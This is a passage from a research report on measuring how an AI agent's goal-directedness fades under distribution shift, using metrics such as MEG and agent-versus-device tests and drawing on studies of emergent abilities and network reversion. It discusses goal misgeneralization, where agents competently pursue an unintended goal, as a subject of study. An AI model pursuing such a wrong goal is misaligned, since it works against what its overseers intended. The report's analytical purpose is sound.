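### The same agent on five scales

A choice among four moves shows how nonlinear that scale is. Suppose the correct move is worth 1, the other three are worth 0, and the agent is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones. The probability of the correct move falls from 1 to 0.7, then 0.4, then 0.25, which is chance.

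| Probability of the correct move | *b* | Normalised return | Jensen–Shannon divergence | MEG as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1.95 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

The normalised return at 0.7 is (0.7 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.6. In this example, MEG is log 4 minus the entropy of the agent's choice. At 0.7 the entropy is −0.7 log 0.7 − 3 × 0.1 log 0.1 = 0.94, and log 4 is 1.39, so MEG is 0.45, which is 32 per cent of its maximum.

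If the probability of the correct move fell linearly as the shift grew, so would normalised return, but MEG would drop steeply at first and then level off near the bottom of the plot. An experimenter who plotted only MEG might report an early collapse, and would struggle to tell an agent that still chose correctly 40 per cent of the time from a random one. The shape of a degradation curve therefore depends as much on the measure of goal-directedness as on the measure of distance.

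### When the goal is unknown

If the experimenter doesn't know the agent's goal, they can use the unknown-utility version of MEG, which is the highest MEG that any utility function in a chosen class achieves. In the example above, suppose an agent gives 70 per cent of its probability to one particular wrong move and 10 per cent to each of the others. Its MEG is about 0.05 for the intended goal but 0.32 if any goal is allowed, because the goal "make that move" predicts its behaviour as well as the intended goal predicts the behaviour of the agent in the table's second row.

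MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right, which is worth +10. The squares between them are a cliff, worth −10 each, and every other square is worth −1. On 30 per cent of moves, wind pushes the agent an extra square up. For the unknown-utility version, a small neural network assigned utilities to squares, and the search adjusted the network to predict the agent's behaviour as well as possible.

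One experiment added random moves to an optimal policy. Known-utility MEG fell from 2.4 at 10 per cent noise to 0.95 at 30 per cent, 0.20 at 50 per cent and 0.003 at 70 per cent. Unknown-utility MEG fell from 26.1 to 11.0, 2.9 and 0.10 at the same noise levels. These declines track noise that the experimenters added by hand, not distance from the training distribution. The experiment shows that MEG falls as a policy becomes less goal-directed, but it doesn't test whether novel inputs have that effect.

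In another experiment, an optimal policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 with the known utility and 34.3 with the unknown utility. If the two experiments are comparable, 10 per cent noise removed 94 per cent of the known-utility score but only 24 per cent of the unknown-utility score. The cliff probably explains the difference. Random slips there greatly reduce average utility, which is all that known-utility MEG depends on. A utility function that penalises the cliff less is much better at predicting an agent that makes such slips.

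The same experiment lengthened the goal from one square to two, three and four. The agent was optimal each time, but its known-utility MEG went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. As MacDermott and colleagues explain, more policies do well on an easier task, so success at it is weaker evidence of a goal. Unknown-utility MEG stayed between 32.1 and 35.4, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal predicted that well. A shift that makes a task easier can therefore lower known-utility MEG without any change in how well the agent pursues its goal. (The 34.3 for the single-square goal is lower than the known-utility figure of 37.8, which reflects the fact that the search doesn't always find the best utility function and gives only a lower bound.)

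Using both versions at each shift size would help distinguish a loss of goal-directedness from a change of goal. An experimenter could find the utility function that best predicts an agent in its training mazes, keep it fixed, and calculate MEG in mazes increasingly different from those. A new search at each shift size would show whether another goal predicted the agent better. Both scores would fall if the agent were becoming less goal-directed, but if it had switched from the cross to the top right corner, the score for the fixed goal would fall while the score from the new search stayed high.

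Loss of skill could still distort this comparison. An agent that bumps against one wall for 200 steps is optimal under a utility function that rewards being next to that wall, so a search over utility functions that can reward any square would rate it as highly goal-directed. The result also depends on which variables the utility function may refer to. If the class of utility functions is expressive enough, every deterministic policy has maximal MEG with respect to its own actions, because "do exactly this" is then a possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would provide little information. But the score can be misleadingly low if the experimenter leaves out the variable that matters.

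Two nearly identical policies can also get very different scores if their first moves lead them to different parts of the environment. A small change in one early decision could therefore look like a sudden change in goal-directedness on a degradation curve. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that "true" goals may be those that keep predicting behaviour across shifts, but leave this idea to future work.

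### Why the probability of being an agent saturates

The agent-and-device test of Orseau and colleagues also scores predictions, but compares a goal with a table of reactions where MEG compares it with a uniform guess. If both models are equally likely beforehand, the probability that a path τ came from an agent is

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)].

In the agent model, each goal determines which moves are best. If there is always one best move out of four, a path with *g* best moves and *w* others has probability ∫(1 − ε)^g (ε/3)^w dε under a given goal, where ε is the error rate and runs from 0 to 1. In the device model, the probabilities of the four moves depend only on the kind of square ahead and the previous move, which together have 24 possible combinations.

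Langosco and colleagues calculated both probabilities for four kinds of script-generated path on a 20-by-20 grid, counting every accessible square as a possible goal. The misgeneralizing policy took the shortest route to where the goal had been in training. The capability failure was the mostly random path described earlier, limited here to 50 random steps. The last column gives the *log-odds*, log p_agt(τ) − log p_dev(τ).

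| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | P(agent) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar start and goal | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 | 15.1 |
| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 | 15.9 |
| Robust policy | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 | 20.0 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 | about −3 |

The test separates the misgeneralizing policy from the capability failure, as Langosco and colleagues intended. The paths were built to be clear examples, so this result validates the method but isn't evidence about trained networks. The probabilities also hide large differences. Log-odds of 15.1 (about 3.6 million to one) and 20.0 (about 485 million to one) both appear as 0.9999.

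This *saturation* makes P(agent) a poor gauge of degree. If each step adds *d* to the log-odds on average, then after T steps

P(agent | τ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*T)).

Suppose an agent's *d* drops from 0.17 to 0.05 as its mazes become less familiar. Each step now provides much less evidence for a goal. Over 200 steps the log-odds fall from 34 to 10, but P(agent) is above 0.9999 in both cases, so its plotted curve stays flat. If *d* then drifts slightly below zero, the curve drops sharply.

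The total log-odds don't saturate, but they tend to be higher for longer paths. Orseau and colleagues' direct route to one balloon had log-odds of 6.9, while the inefficient 66-step route to another had 11.5. Dividing by the number of steps gives a better measure. The 66-step route then scores 0.17 per step, and the direct route scores more if it took fewer than 40 steps. It probably did, because even the difficult balloon in that grid is only 36 steps away.

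Log-odds per step may also help distinguish fading goal-directedness from some kinds of lost skill. A path of 100 random moves had log-odds of −0.02 per step, because neither a goal nor a table of reactions predicts random moves well. A path that ran in circles for 25 steps had −0.78, because a very simple table predicts it. If an agent gradually became random, its log-odds per step should therefore approach zero, but if it repeated the same bad reaction, they should fall well below zero.

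A score of zero doesn't always mean an absence of purpose. In a straight corridor, "keep going" predicts a purposeful agent about as well as "head for the cross", so a maze needs bends and junctions to reveal a goal. The agent model's score also includes a fixed penalty because the goal has to be inferred from the path, and this penalty matters more on short paths. A change of goal can reverse the result. Orseau and colleagues made a path that headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An agent model limited to one goal predicted this path far worse than the device model did, with log-odds of about −28. An agent model that allowed occasional switches gave +34. Langosco and colleagues did not allow for switches, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes intractable in complex environments.

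### Separating effort from ability

All these scores tend to fall when an agent loses skill, even if it makes full use of what skill remains. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that AI researchers often equate goal-directedness with performance. They define it instead as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

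GD = (E[R_agent] − E[R_random]) / (E[R_capable] − E[R_random])

This is normalised return with a different upper limit, R_capable, which is the return of the best policy at the agent's own level of ability. An agent with poor skills can therefore score 1 if it uses them fully.

Everitt and colleagues estimate that ceiling by breaking a task into subtasks. In one task, a language model must build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure each one as often as it likes, with random errors of around 10 per cent. In one subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of a single block, and the researchers record its error. They then simulate the main task 10,000 times. Each simulation adds errors drawn from the subtask to the real block heights, then picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average true height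 of these towers is the height the model could have achieved with the measuring skill it showed in the subtask.

With five blocks, two picked at random have an average total height of 15 cm, and the two tallest total 17.5 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16.4 cm, while the simulation gives 16.6 cm. Its normalised return is 1.4/2.5 = 0.56, but its goal-directedness is 1.4/1.6 = 0.88. Most of its shortfall from 17.5 cm comes from poor measurement.

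The method assumes that the model shows its full ability in the subtask and understands how the subtasks fit together. A score above 1 means that the experimenter has misjudged the model's ability. Everitt and colleagues left out runs that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually around 100. Such runs were rare for the larger models they tested, but leaving them out of a degradation curve could remove exactly the episodes in which an agent had become aimless.

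To use this measure as the shift grows, researchers would have to repeat the subtasks at each distance, because the model's ability may decline too. The score also becomes unstable as the ceiling approaches the random baseline. For example, if the simulated towers averaged only 15.2 cm, an error of 0.1 cm in the model's average would change its score by 0.5.

A more serious problem for treating fading as a fall in *b* is that Everitt and colleagues' measure would count a loss of precision that affects every decision equally as lost ability. The measure detects an agent that does worse on a long task than its performance on short ones would imply. Suppose the subtask for a maze agent is to choose the correct exit at a single junction. An agent whose *b* has fallen will make more mistakes there too, so the simulation will predict poor results for the whole maze. The agent will match that prediction,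 and its goal-directedness will be close to 1. The two definitions therefore disagree about this case, and more data about the agent's moves would not settle which is right.

Arghal and colleagues tried to allow for lost ability by examining the language model's internal activity. They trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads this activity, to reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using, and then compared the model's moves with the best moves on that map. About 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one, so many errors may have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid. However, a randomly chosen wrong move would sometimes be right on the reconstructed grid too, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid better. The probe's map is therefore at best a rough guide to what the model represents.

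### Goals that behaviour can't distinguish

Even complete knowledge of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to identify its goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) puts two goals in the same behaviour class if they lead to the same policy in every history the agent could encounter. The agent's path then carries exactly as much information about its goal as about the goal's class. Under the training conditions in CoinRun, "get the coin" and "run to the end" belong to one class, so no amount of watching the agent could show which goal it has.

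Moving the coin separates goals that fit the agent's behaviour equally well in training. A series of shifts can therefore reveal more about an agent's goal than its training environment could, which favours measuring at many distances. Langosco and colleagues cite Amin and Singh's distinction between this kind of ambiguity and a formal kind, in which doubling all rewards changes no behaviour. MEG is designed to ignore the formal kind. As Arghal and colleagues recount, Amin and Singh also showed that an observer who can design environments could in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions. One of these, that the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalises perfectly to new environments, excludes any gradual loss of goal-directedness.

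Rajcic and Søgaard argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that neither behaviour nor a network's internal states allow an objective measurement of goal-directedness. They recommend studying it as a property that emerges in systems of interacting agents. Much of their objection seems right. Orseau and colleagues call their own definition relative because the result depends on the observer's prior assumptions, and MEG depends on the experimenter's choice of utilities and variables.

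This relativity matters less for a degradation curve, because the curve compares an agent with itself. If the observer keeps the same models and the same set of goals at every distance, a fall in the score shows that those goals predict the agent's behaviour less well than before. This is a narrower finding than "the agent has become less purposeful", because an agent competently pursuing a goal outside the set will also seem less goal-directed. Enlarging the set makes this error less likely but raises the chance that some goal will happen to fit aimless behaviour. MEG is more prone to such accidental fits because it uses the best-fitting goal in the set, whereas Orseau and colleagues average over all the goals, so each added goal reduces the weight of the others.

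## Does a smooth average curve show that individual agents fade smoothly?

Each point on a degradation curve is usually the mean score across many levels at one shift size, often with several separately trained copies of the agent. This mean could decline smoothly because the score declines smoothly in every level, or because the agent fails suddenly at different shift sizes in different levels.

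Suppose an experimenter tests an agent in ten levels and adds noise to its observations in ten steps. In the first level, the agent heads straight for the cross until the noise reaches step 1, then wanders aimlessly. In the second level, this happens at step 2, and so on up to the tenth. If purposeful behaviour scores 1 and aimless behaviour scores 0, the average falls by 0.1 at each step, from 0.9 at step 1 to 0 at step 10. The plot is a straight line, although no level ever scores between 0 and 1. The plot would look the same if the score in every level fell by 0.1 at each step.

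If each level *i* has its own breaking point *c*ᵢ, at which the score drops from 1 to 0, then

average score at distance *d* = share of levels with *c*ᵢ > *d*.

The curve therefore shows only how the breaking points are distributed. Evenly spaced breaking points produce a straight line, and breaking points clustered around one distance produce a smooth S-shape.

How an agent's mistakes are spread across levels matters when judging how much harm it could do with a wrong goal. Suppose that, at some distance from the training distribution, an agent repeatedly chooses between two moves and picks the right one for its goal 75 per cent of the time on average. If it is 75 per cent accurate in every level, it completes a ten-move plan without a mistake in about 6 per cent of attempts. If it is perfect in half the levels and chooses at random in the others, it completes the plan in about 50 per cent.

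Averaging over distances hides even more. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) describes three hypothetical agents that face a steadily worsening shift. All three have an average return of 10, but the first agent's return stays constant, the second's declines slowly, and the third's starts highest and ends lowest.

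### Averaged learning curves in animals

Psychologists who study learning have long known that an average curve can misrepresent individuals. *Slow or sudden*, a review of that research, traces the concern to Krechevsky, who insisted in the 1930s on studying individual animals, and to Estes, who returned to it in the 1950s. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recounts Estes's warning that an endless variety of individual curves could lie behind the same mean curve. For example, if people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, the average can still rise gradually, because at each stage it mixes those who have the rule with those who don't.

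In conditioned responding, an animal learns to react to a signal that predicts something important, such as food. Gallistel and colleagues argued in 2004 that the familiar gradual learning curve is an artefact of averaging over subjects, as *The acquisition of conditioned responding* explains. Each animal may start responding abruptly, and differences in when the animals start are enough to make the average smooth.

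In *Autoshaped Head Poking in the Mouse*, Papachristos and Gallistel (2006) studied individual mice that were learning to poke their heads in anticipation, using an algorithm that finds changes of slope in a running total of responses. In most mice the increases were abrupt and tended to come between sessions. Averaging can hide such breaks completely. In *Improving Accuracy and Temporal Resolution of Learning Curve Estimation*, a conventional average over 20 subjects gave a smooth S-shaped curve with no sign of the breaks between sessions, although those breaks had substantial effects.

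People show a similar pattern. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four tasks in which a smooth curve fitted the group's improvement very well. Yet a smooth curve best described only 14 to 22 per cent of the participants, depending on the task. The others' progress included sudden steps.

These studies show that, in practice, a smooth average curve often comes from individuals that change suddenly. But they concern learning over time in animals and people, so they aren't evidence that trained networks fail abruptly.

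Averaging can also distort the shape of a curve when every individual changes smoothly. According to *Refining the Law of Practice*, the "power law" that seemed to describe how people speed up with practice was an artefact of averaging people who each followed an exponential curve. *Power laws of learning and forgetting* cites simulations in which averages of several kinds of curve tended towards power laws. The same could happen with fading. Suppose one agent loses 10 per cent of its remaining goal-directedness with each unit of distance and another loses 50 per cent. Their average falls by 30 per cent over the first unit but by only 12 per cent over the sixth, so the decline seems to level off even though neither agent's rate of loss has changed.

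AI researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they can freeze a network and test it in the same level at every distance from the training distribution. Psychologists can't return an animal to its state before the first trial.

### How a deadline turns a smooth decline into a sudden one

The opposite mistake is to infer a sudden failure from a score that drops suddenly. The following calculation, done for this report, uses no experimental data. An agent must reach a cross 20 squares ahead of it on a line that extends infinitely behind it. At each step, it moves one square forward with probability *p* and one square back otherwise. It gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 squares per step on average, so it needs 20/(2*p* − 1) steps on average to arrive. Its efficiency, defined here as 20 divided by this expected number of steps, is therefore 2*p* − 1.

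The experimenter might instead record whether the agent arrives within *n* steps. If *S*ₙ is its position after *n* steps, supposing that it keeps walking after it reaches the cross, the chance of arriving in time is

P(arrival within *n* steps) = P(*S*ₙ ≥ 20) + [*p*/(1 − *p*)]²⁰ × P(*S*ₙ < −20).

The first term covers walks that are at or past the cross at the deadline, and the second covers walks that reached the cross earlier and then drifted back.

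| Chance of a forward step | Expected steps | Efficiency | Chance of arriving within 60 steps | Chance of arriving within 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 33 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If each row represents one more unit of distance from the training distribution, efficiency falls by 0.2 per unit. With a limit of 60 steps, the success rate barely changes between the first two rows, then drops from 1.00 to 0.21 over the next two. With a limit of 200 steps, like the one in Brown and Young's mazes, the success rate stays close to 1 until the last row.

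The way an agent chooses its moves can have a similar effect. The table assumes that the agent draws each move at random according to the network's probabilities, but some experimenters make an agent always take its most probable move. With the same network, such an agent would walk straight to the cross in the first four rows, and would walk away from it forever once the probability of a forward step dropped below 0.5. The agent's behavior really does change suddenly in this case, even though the network's probabilities change smoothly.

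### Sudden abilities in language models

Researchers disagree about whether a similar distortion explains some sudden improvements in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models perform close to chance until they reach a certain scale, and then perform far better. The paper plots performance against model size or training compute rather than distribution shift, but the dispute is also about whether a curve's shape comes from the system or from the score.

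Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the score is often responsible. Language models produce text in small units called tokens. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and an answer needs *L* correct tokens, then

accuracy ≈ *p*^*L*.

As per-token accuracy *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the chance of a correct five-token answer rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.59. The formula, *p*⁵, treats errors as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. The maze agent that had to pass ten junctions without a mistake showed the same effect.

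Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on arithmetic problems with the GPT-3 family of models. On the longer answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens fell smoothly. Small models that had seemed unable to do the problems scored above chance once there were enough test questions to measure a very low success rate. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under two scores, neither of which gives credit for a nearly right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks by counting a success only when a network classified every image in a set correctly.

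A smoother score isn't always better. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 when adding 4237 and 5487 gets only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) similarly argues that the dispute is partly about what a score reveals about mastery of the task. The right score for an agent also depends on the question. The chance of a forward step better shows whether the agent still tends towards its goal, but success within a deadline is an appropriate score for a delivery robot whose battery lasts 60 steps.

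Later studies have found some sudden abilities that don't disappear under continuous scores, a possibility Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared their exam results with their *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly they predict their training text. On two sets of exam questions, the models did no better than guessing until this loss fell to about 2.2. The same threshold appeared in a continuous score, the probability that a model gave to the correct answer. As the loss fell further, performance climbed gradually, so the curve bends rather than jumps. An agent's goal-directedness could follow a similar curve, staying high up to a certain distance from the training distribution and then declining smoothly.

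*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in several continuous measures at once, which are harder to attribute to the choice of score. By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. But Sun and Wang fitted their curves to populations of 1,186 and 4,569 models. Estes's warning also applies to these curves, because a smooth curve for a population can't rule out sudden changes within a single family of models.

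*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is the study most relevant to fading because it tests networks under a distribution shift. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. For each model size, they trained 200 networks that differed only in their *seed*, the number that determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training examples. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

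As the networks got larger, the most common score jumped from low to high, while the average score and the share of networks that succeeded changed more gradually. The scores still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring hadn't created the clusters. An average over seeds can therefore be a score that few individual networks get. The experiment varied the size of the networks but not the length of the test numbers, so it doesn't show whether a single network would fail gradually or abruptly as the numbers grew longer.

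### Telling fading from a mixture

An experimenter who keeps the individual scores as well as their mean can check for mixtures directly. At a distance where the average score is about half its original value, the possible explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Scores across levels | Repeated runs in one level | Moves within an episode | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness fades everywhere | One cluster near the average | Middling on average | Scattered errors throughout | Similar curves |
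| Each level fails suddenly | Two clusters | Consistently high or consistently low | Nearly all right, or no better than chance | Two clusters of levels for each seed |
| Each seed fails suddenly | One cluster for any one seed | Consistently high or consistently low | Nearly all right, or no better than chance | Two clusters of seeds |
| The agent alternates between purpose and aimlessness | One broad cluster | Varied | Long faultless stretches between aimless ones | Similar curves |
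| The agent switches to a second goal in some levels | Two clusters when scored on the first goal | Consistently high or consistently low | Nearly all right for one goal or the other | Switches may come at different distances |

Real agents may combine several of these, and levels differ in difficulty, so the clusters will rarely be this clean. Zhao and colleagues checked theirs with *Hartigan's dip test*, which measures how far a set of scores departs from the closest distribution with a single peak. One could apply the same test to an agent's scores at each distance. The scores must be continuous, because a record of whether the agent arrived contains only zeros and ones, which would form two clusters under any explanation. Thresholds can also hide clusters, as Zhao and colleagues found when their continuous measure showed some among weak models whose accuracy looked similar.

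Repeated runs solve part of this problem, just as they separate random errors from consistent ones at a single junction. In 20 runs of each level, an agent with an even chance of arriving in time everywhere will usually do so between 6 and 14 times. One that has failed completely in half the levels will arrive every time in some and never in others. The variance of the scores separates in the same way:

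total variance = variance between the levels' averages + average variance within a level.

Sudden failures in different levels increase the first term, while random errors in every level increase the second. If the agent and the environment are both deterministic, every run in a level will be identical, so the experimenter will have to vary something minor, such as the starting square.

Differences in difficulty also increase the first term, even if goal-directedness fades in every level, so it is better to follow each level across all the distances. This is easiest with a shift that doesn't change the layout, such as camera noise, because enlarging a maze from eight squares to thirty makes it a different maze. As a control for simulated environments, Fujimoto and colleagues suggest running an agent twice with the same random seed and introducing the shift in only one of the runs. The two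 runs are identical up to that moment, so the shift must cause any later difference.

The experimenter can then line up the levels at the distance where each one first dropped below half its original score, and average them again. If the failures were sudden, the new average will drop sharply at that point. But noise alone can produce a small version of this drop, because choosing the first low score in each level tends to pick out unlucky runs. Using half of the runs to find these distances and the other half to plot the average avoids this.

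Moves within an episode can reveal a mixture that the episode's overall score would hide. On the 20-square line, an agent with a 0.7 chance of stepping forward makes about seven forward steps in most blocks of ten. Another agent might always step forward for 40 per cent of the episode and move at random for the rest. It also steps forward 70 per cent of the time overall, but its blocks tend to contain either ten forward steps or about five. The mostly random path that Langosco and colleagues used to represent a capability failure is this second kind of mixture. In a maze, the comparison should use junctions where a wrong turn sets the agent back by about the same amount, because a fading agent also makes more mistakes where they matter less.

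The number of seeds limits what an experimenter can detect. Fujimoto and colleagues use ten by default, which would almost certainly reveal an even split between networks that fail suddenly and networks that don't. But if only one network in ten fails suddenly, there is a 35 per cent chance that a sample of ten will include none. Zhao and colleagues trained between 80 and 250 networks for each condition.

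A low score needs a further check because a network may be competently applying a different rule, as another of their experiments shows. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules, one based on grammatical structure and the other on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the rules gave different answers, so that following the structural rule would score 100 per cent and following the word-order rule would score 0. Networks with three layers clustered around 70 per cent and seemed to follow neither rule consistently. Most of those with six layers scored 100 per cent, while some scored 0. An average of 70 per cent could therefore also come from seventy networks that follow the structural rule and thirty that follow the word-order rule.

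An agent that heads for the top right corner in a growing share of mazes would produce the same kind of misleading average. Instead of recalculating MEG, the experimenter can more simply measure how efficiently the agent travels to whichever of the two destinations it reaches first. This efficiency stays high if only the goal has changed. The experimenter should score a random policy the same way, since it will sometimes reach one of the destinations by luck.

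## Why would a neural network's behaviour fade towards a default?

Experiments on classifiers suggest one reason an agent might gradually become less purposeful. As a network's inputs become less familiar, its outputs often drift towards one fixed answer, roughly the best it could give without seeing the input. An agent with such a network would respond less and less to its surroundings. But most of the evidence comes from networks that make a single prediction, so applying it to an agent that makes hundreds of moves in a row is an inference.

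### The best answer without seeing the input

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and 70 per cent of its training photographs show cats. If it had to give the same output for every photograph, its best choice would be "cat, with probability 0.7". Kang and colleagues, who introduced the OOD score, call this the *optimal constant solution* (OCS):

OCS = the output *f* that minimises (1/N) Σ L(*f*, *y*ᵢ)

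N is the number of training examples, *y*ᵢ is the correct answer for example *i*, and L is the loss, or penalty, for giving output *f* when the answer is *y*ᵢ. The OCS therefore depends on the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, it is the share of each label in the training data. For squared error, it is the average of the correct values. Gaussian negative log-likelihood trains a network to predict a number and a margin of error for it. Its OCS is the average value with a wide margin.

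Kang and colleagues trained networks with these three losses on eight datasets, which included photographs of objects, animals and faces, images of skin lesions, and product reviews. They then tested the networks on blurred or noisy versions of the images, sketches instead of photographs, skin lesions of patients from other countries, and reviews by other customers. The higher a test set's OOD score, the closer the outputs were to the OCS. The trend was fairly consistent across all three losses and across both convolutional networks and transformers.

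A simpler explanation, that unfamiliar inputs just make a network's outputs smaller, can't account for every case. When a classifier's scores all shrink towards zero, its probabilities become equal, which matches the optimal constant solution (OCS) if every label is equally common. But the networks that predicted their own margin of error gave wider margins as the shift grew, so at least one of their outputs got larger.

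The review result is less persuasive than the others. To amplify the shift, Kang and colleagues kept only the test reviews that the network had misclassified. Networks are usually less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the average output towards the OCS. All the results are also averages over whole test sets, which could hide sudden reversion on individual images.

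Distance from the OCS doesn't show whether the remaining response is correct, which is the bigger gap in the evidence for gradual fading. Given a 6 turned nearly upside down, a network might weakly favour either "6" or "9", and the two outputs could be equally close to the OCS. An agent fades in the sense used here only if its weakening response still favours its original goal.

### How the signal shrinks

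Each layer of a typical network multiplies the features it receives, φ, by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants *b* called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ:

next features = σ(Wφ + *b*)

The term Wφ depends on the input, while the biases *b* (unrelated to the rationality parameter) are the same for every input. Kang and colleagues propose that the network reverts to its default in stages. Training tunes W to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. The features of an unfamiliar input point partly in other directions, to which W responds weakly, so Wφ is smaller and the signal weakens at each layer. If each layer passed on 80 per cent as much of an unfamiliar signal as of a familiar one, the unfamiliar signal would be about half as strong as the familiar one after three layers and 11 per cent as strong after ten. The biases don't shrink,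 so they increasingly determine the output.

They checked each stage in networks that classified handwritten digits or small photographs, using rotated digits and noisy photographs as unfamiliar inputs. As the rotation or noise increased, Wφ became smaller in the later layers, and a smaller share of the features lay along the main directions of W. They also calculated the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, leaving only the biases, and it closely matched the OCS. A larger network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs, showed the same trends.

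The accompanying theory covers a much simpler case. It assumes two labels, +1 and −1, inputs of length at most 1, and a network of *ReLU* units, which output max(0, *x*) for an input *x*. At first the network has no biases. Training proceeds in infinitely small steps and fits every example. Kang and colleagues then prove three results:

- On the training distribution, the average size of the features at every layer has a lower limit, because the network needs a strong signal to separate the labels.
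- In a deep and wide enough network, each weight matrix responds to almost a single direction. If unfamiliar features have little strength along that direction at any one layer, the size of the final output has an upper limit.
- With one bias added at the end, that bias is proportional to the sum of the labels of the training examples that the network separates least clearly.

The second result assumes that unfamiliar features miss the important direction. Kang and colleagues hypothesise this and support it with measurements, but don't prove it. The result's upper limit also contains a term that doesn't go to zero as layers are added, so some signal could survive. The third result yields the OCS only if the hardest examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set. The theory therefore makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't show that it must operate.

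*On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) offers a related explanation. It treats a prediction as a sum of corrections learned from the training examples, each weighted by how similarly the network processes that example and the new input. An input unlike any training example receives "weak or ambiguous corrections". Weak corrections would leave the output close to a default, but ambiguous ones could push it towards a wrong answer.

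### Inputs that strengthen the signal

Even image classifiers do not always revert to the default. Kang and colleagues made *adversarial* digits by changing each image slightly in whatever way most increased the network's error. These digits had a higher OOD score than ordinary ones, but the network's outputs were further from the OCS and its features were larger at every layer. The changes probably aligned the images more closely with the network's weights.

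The other exception, which involved no deliberate attack, was a network that estimated people's ages from their faces. Its predictions reverted towards the OCS when the photographs were blurry. But when the photographs contained impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, its predictions moved away from the OCS, towards higher ages. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Similarly, an agent that heads for red crosses might respond more strongly than ever in a building with red walls. The effect depends on whether the unfamiliar input contains more or less of whatever the network responds to.

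Suppose the network gives four actions scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the agent chooses each with probability proportional to exp(score). It takes the first action with probability 0.71. Halving the scores reduces this to 0.48, and doubling them raises it to 0.95. A change in the strength of the signal therefore acts like a change in the rationality parameter in the same direction.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the scores of a ReLU classifier can grow without limit. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and its scores are linear within each one. If we multiply an input *x* by an increasing factor α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the score of class *k* is

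score*ₖ*(α*x*) = α(*v*ₖ · *x*) + *a*ₖ

where *v*ₖ and *a*ₖ are constants for that region. The gap between the two highest scores grows in proportion to α, so the probability of the top class approaches 1. The proof requires that no two classes have identical *v*ₖ, which is almost always true of a trained network.

Networks became highly confident at fairly modest distances from the training data. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied their pixel values until the network was 99.9 per cent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled inputs weren't valid images, because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. But when they forced the values back into the valid range, at least 98.7 per cent of the images in each case still gave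 confidence above 95 per cent.

Their results for ordinary unfamiliar images look more like reversion. This table gives the average probability of the top class:

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Other image collections | Random noise | Even guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.49–0.82 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.98 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
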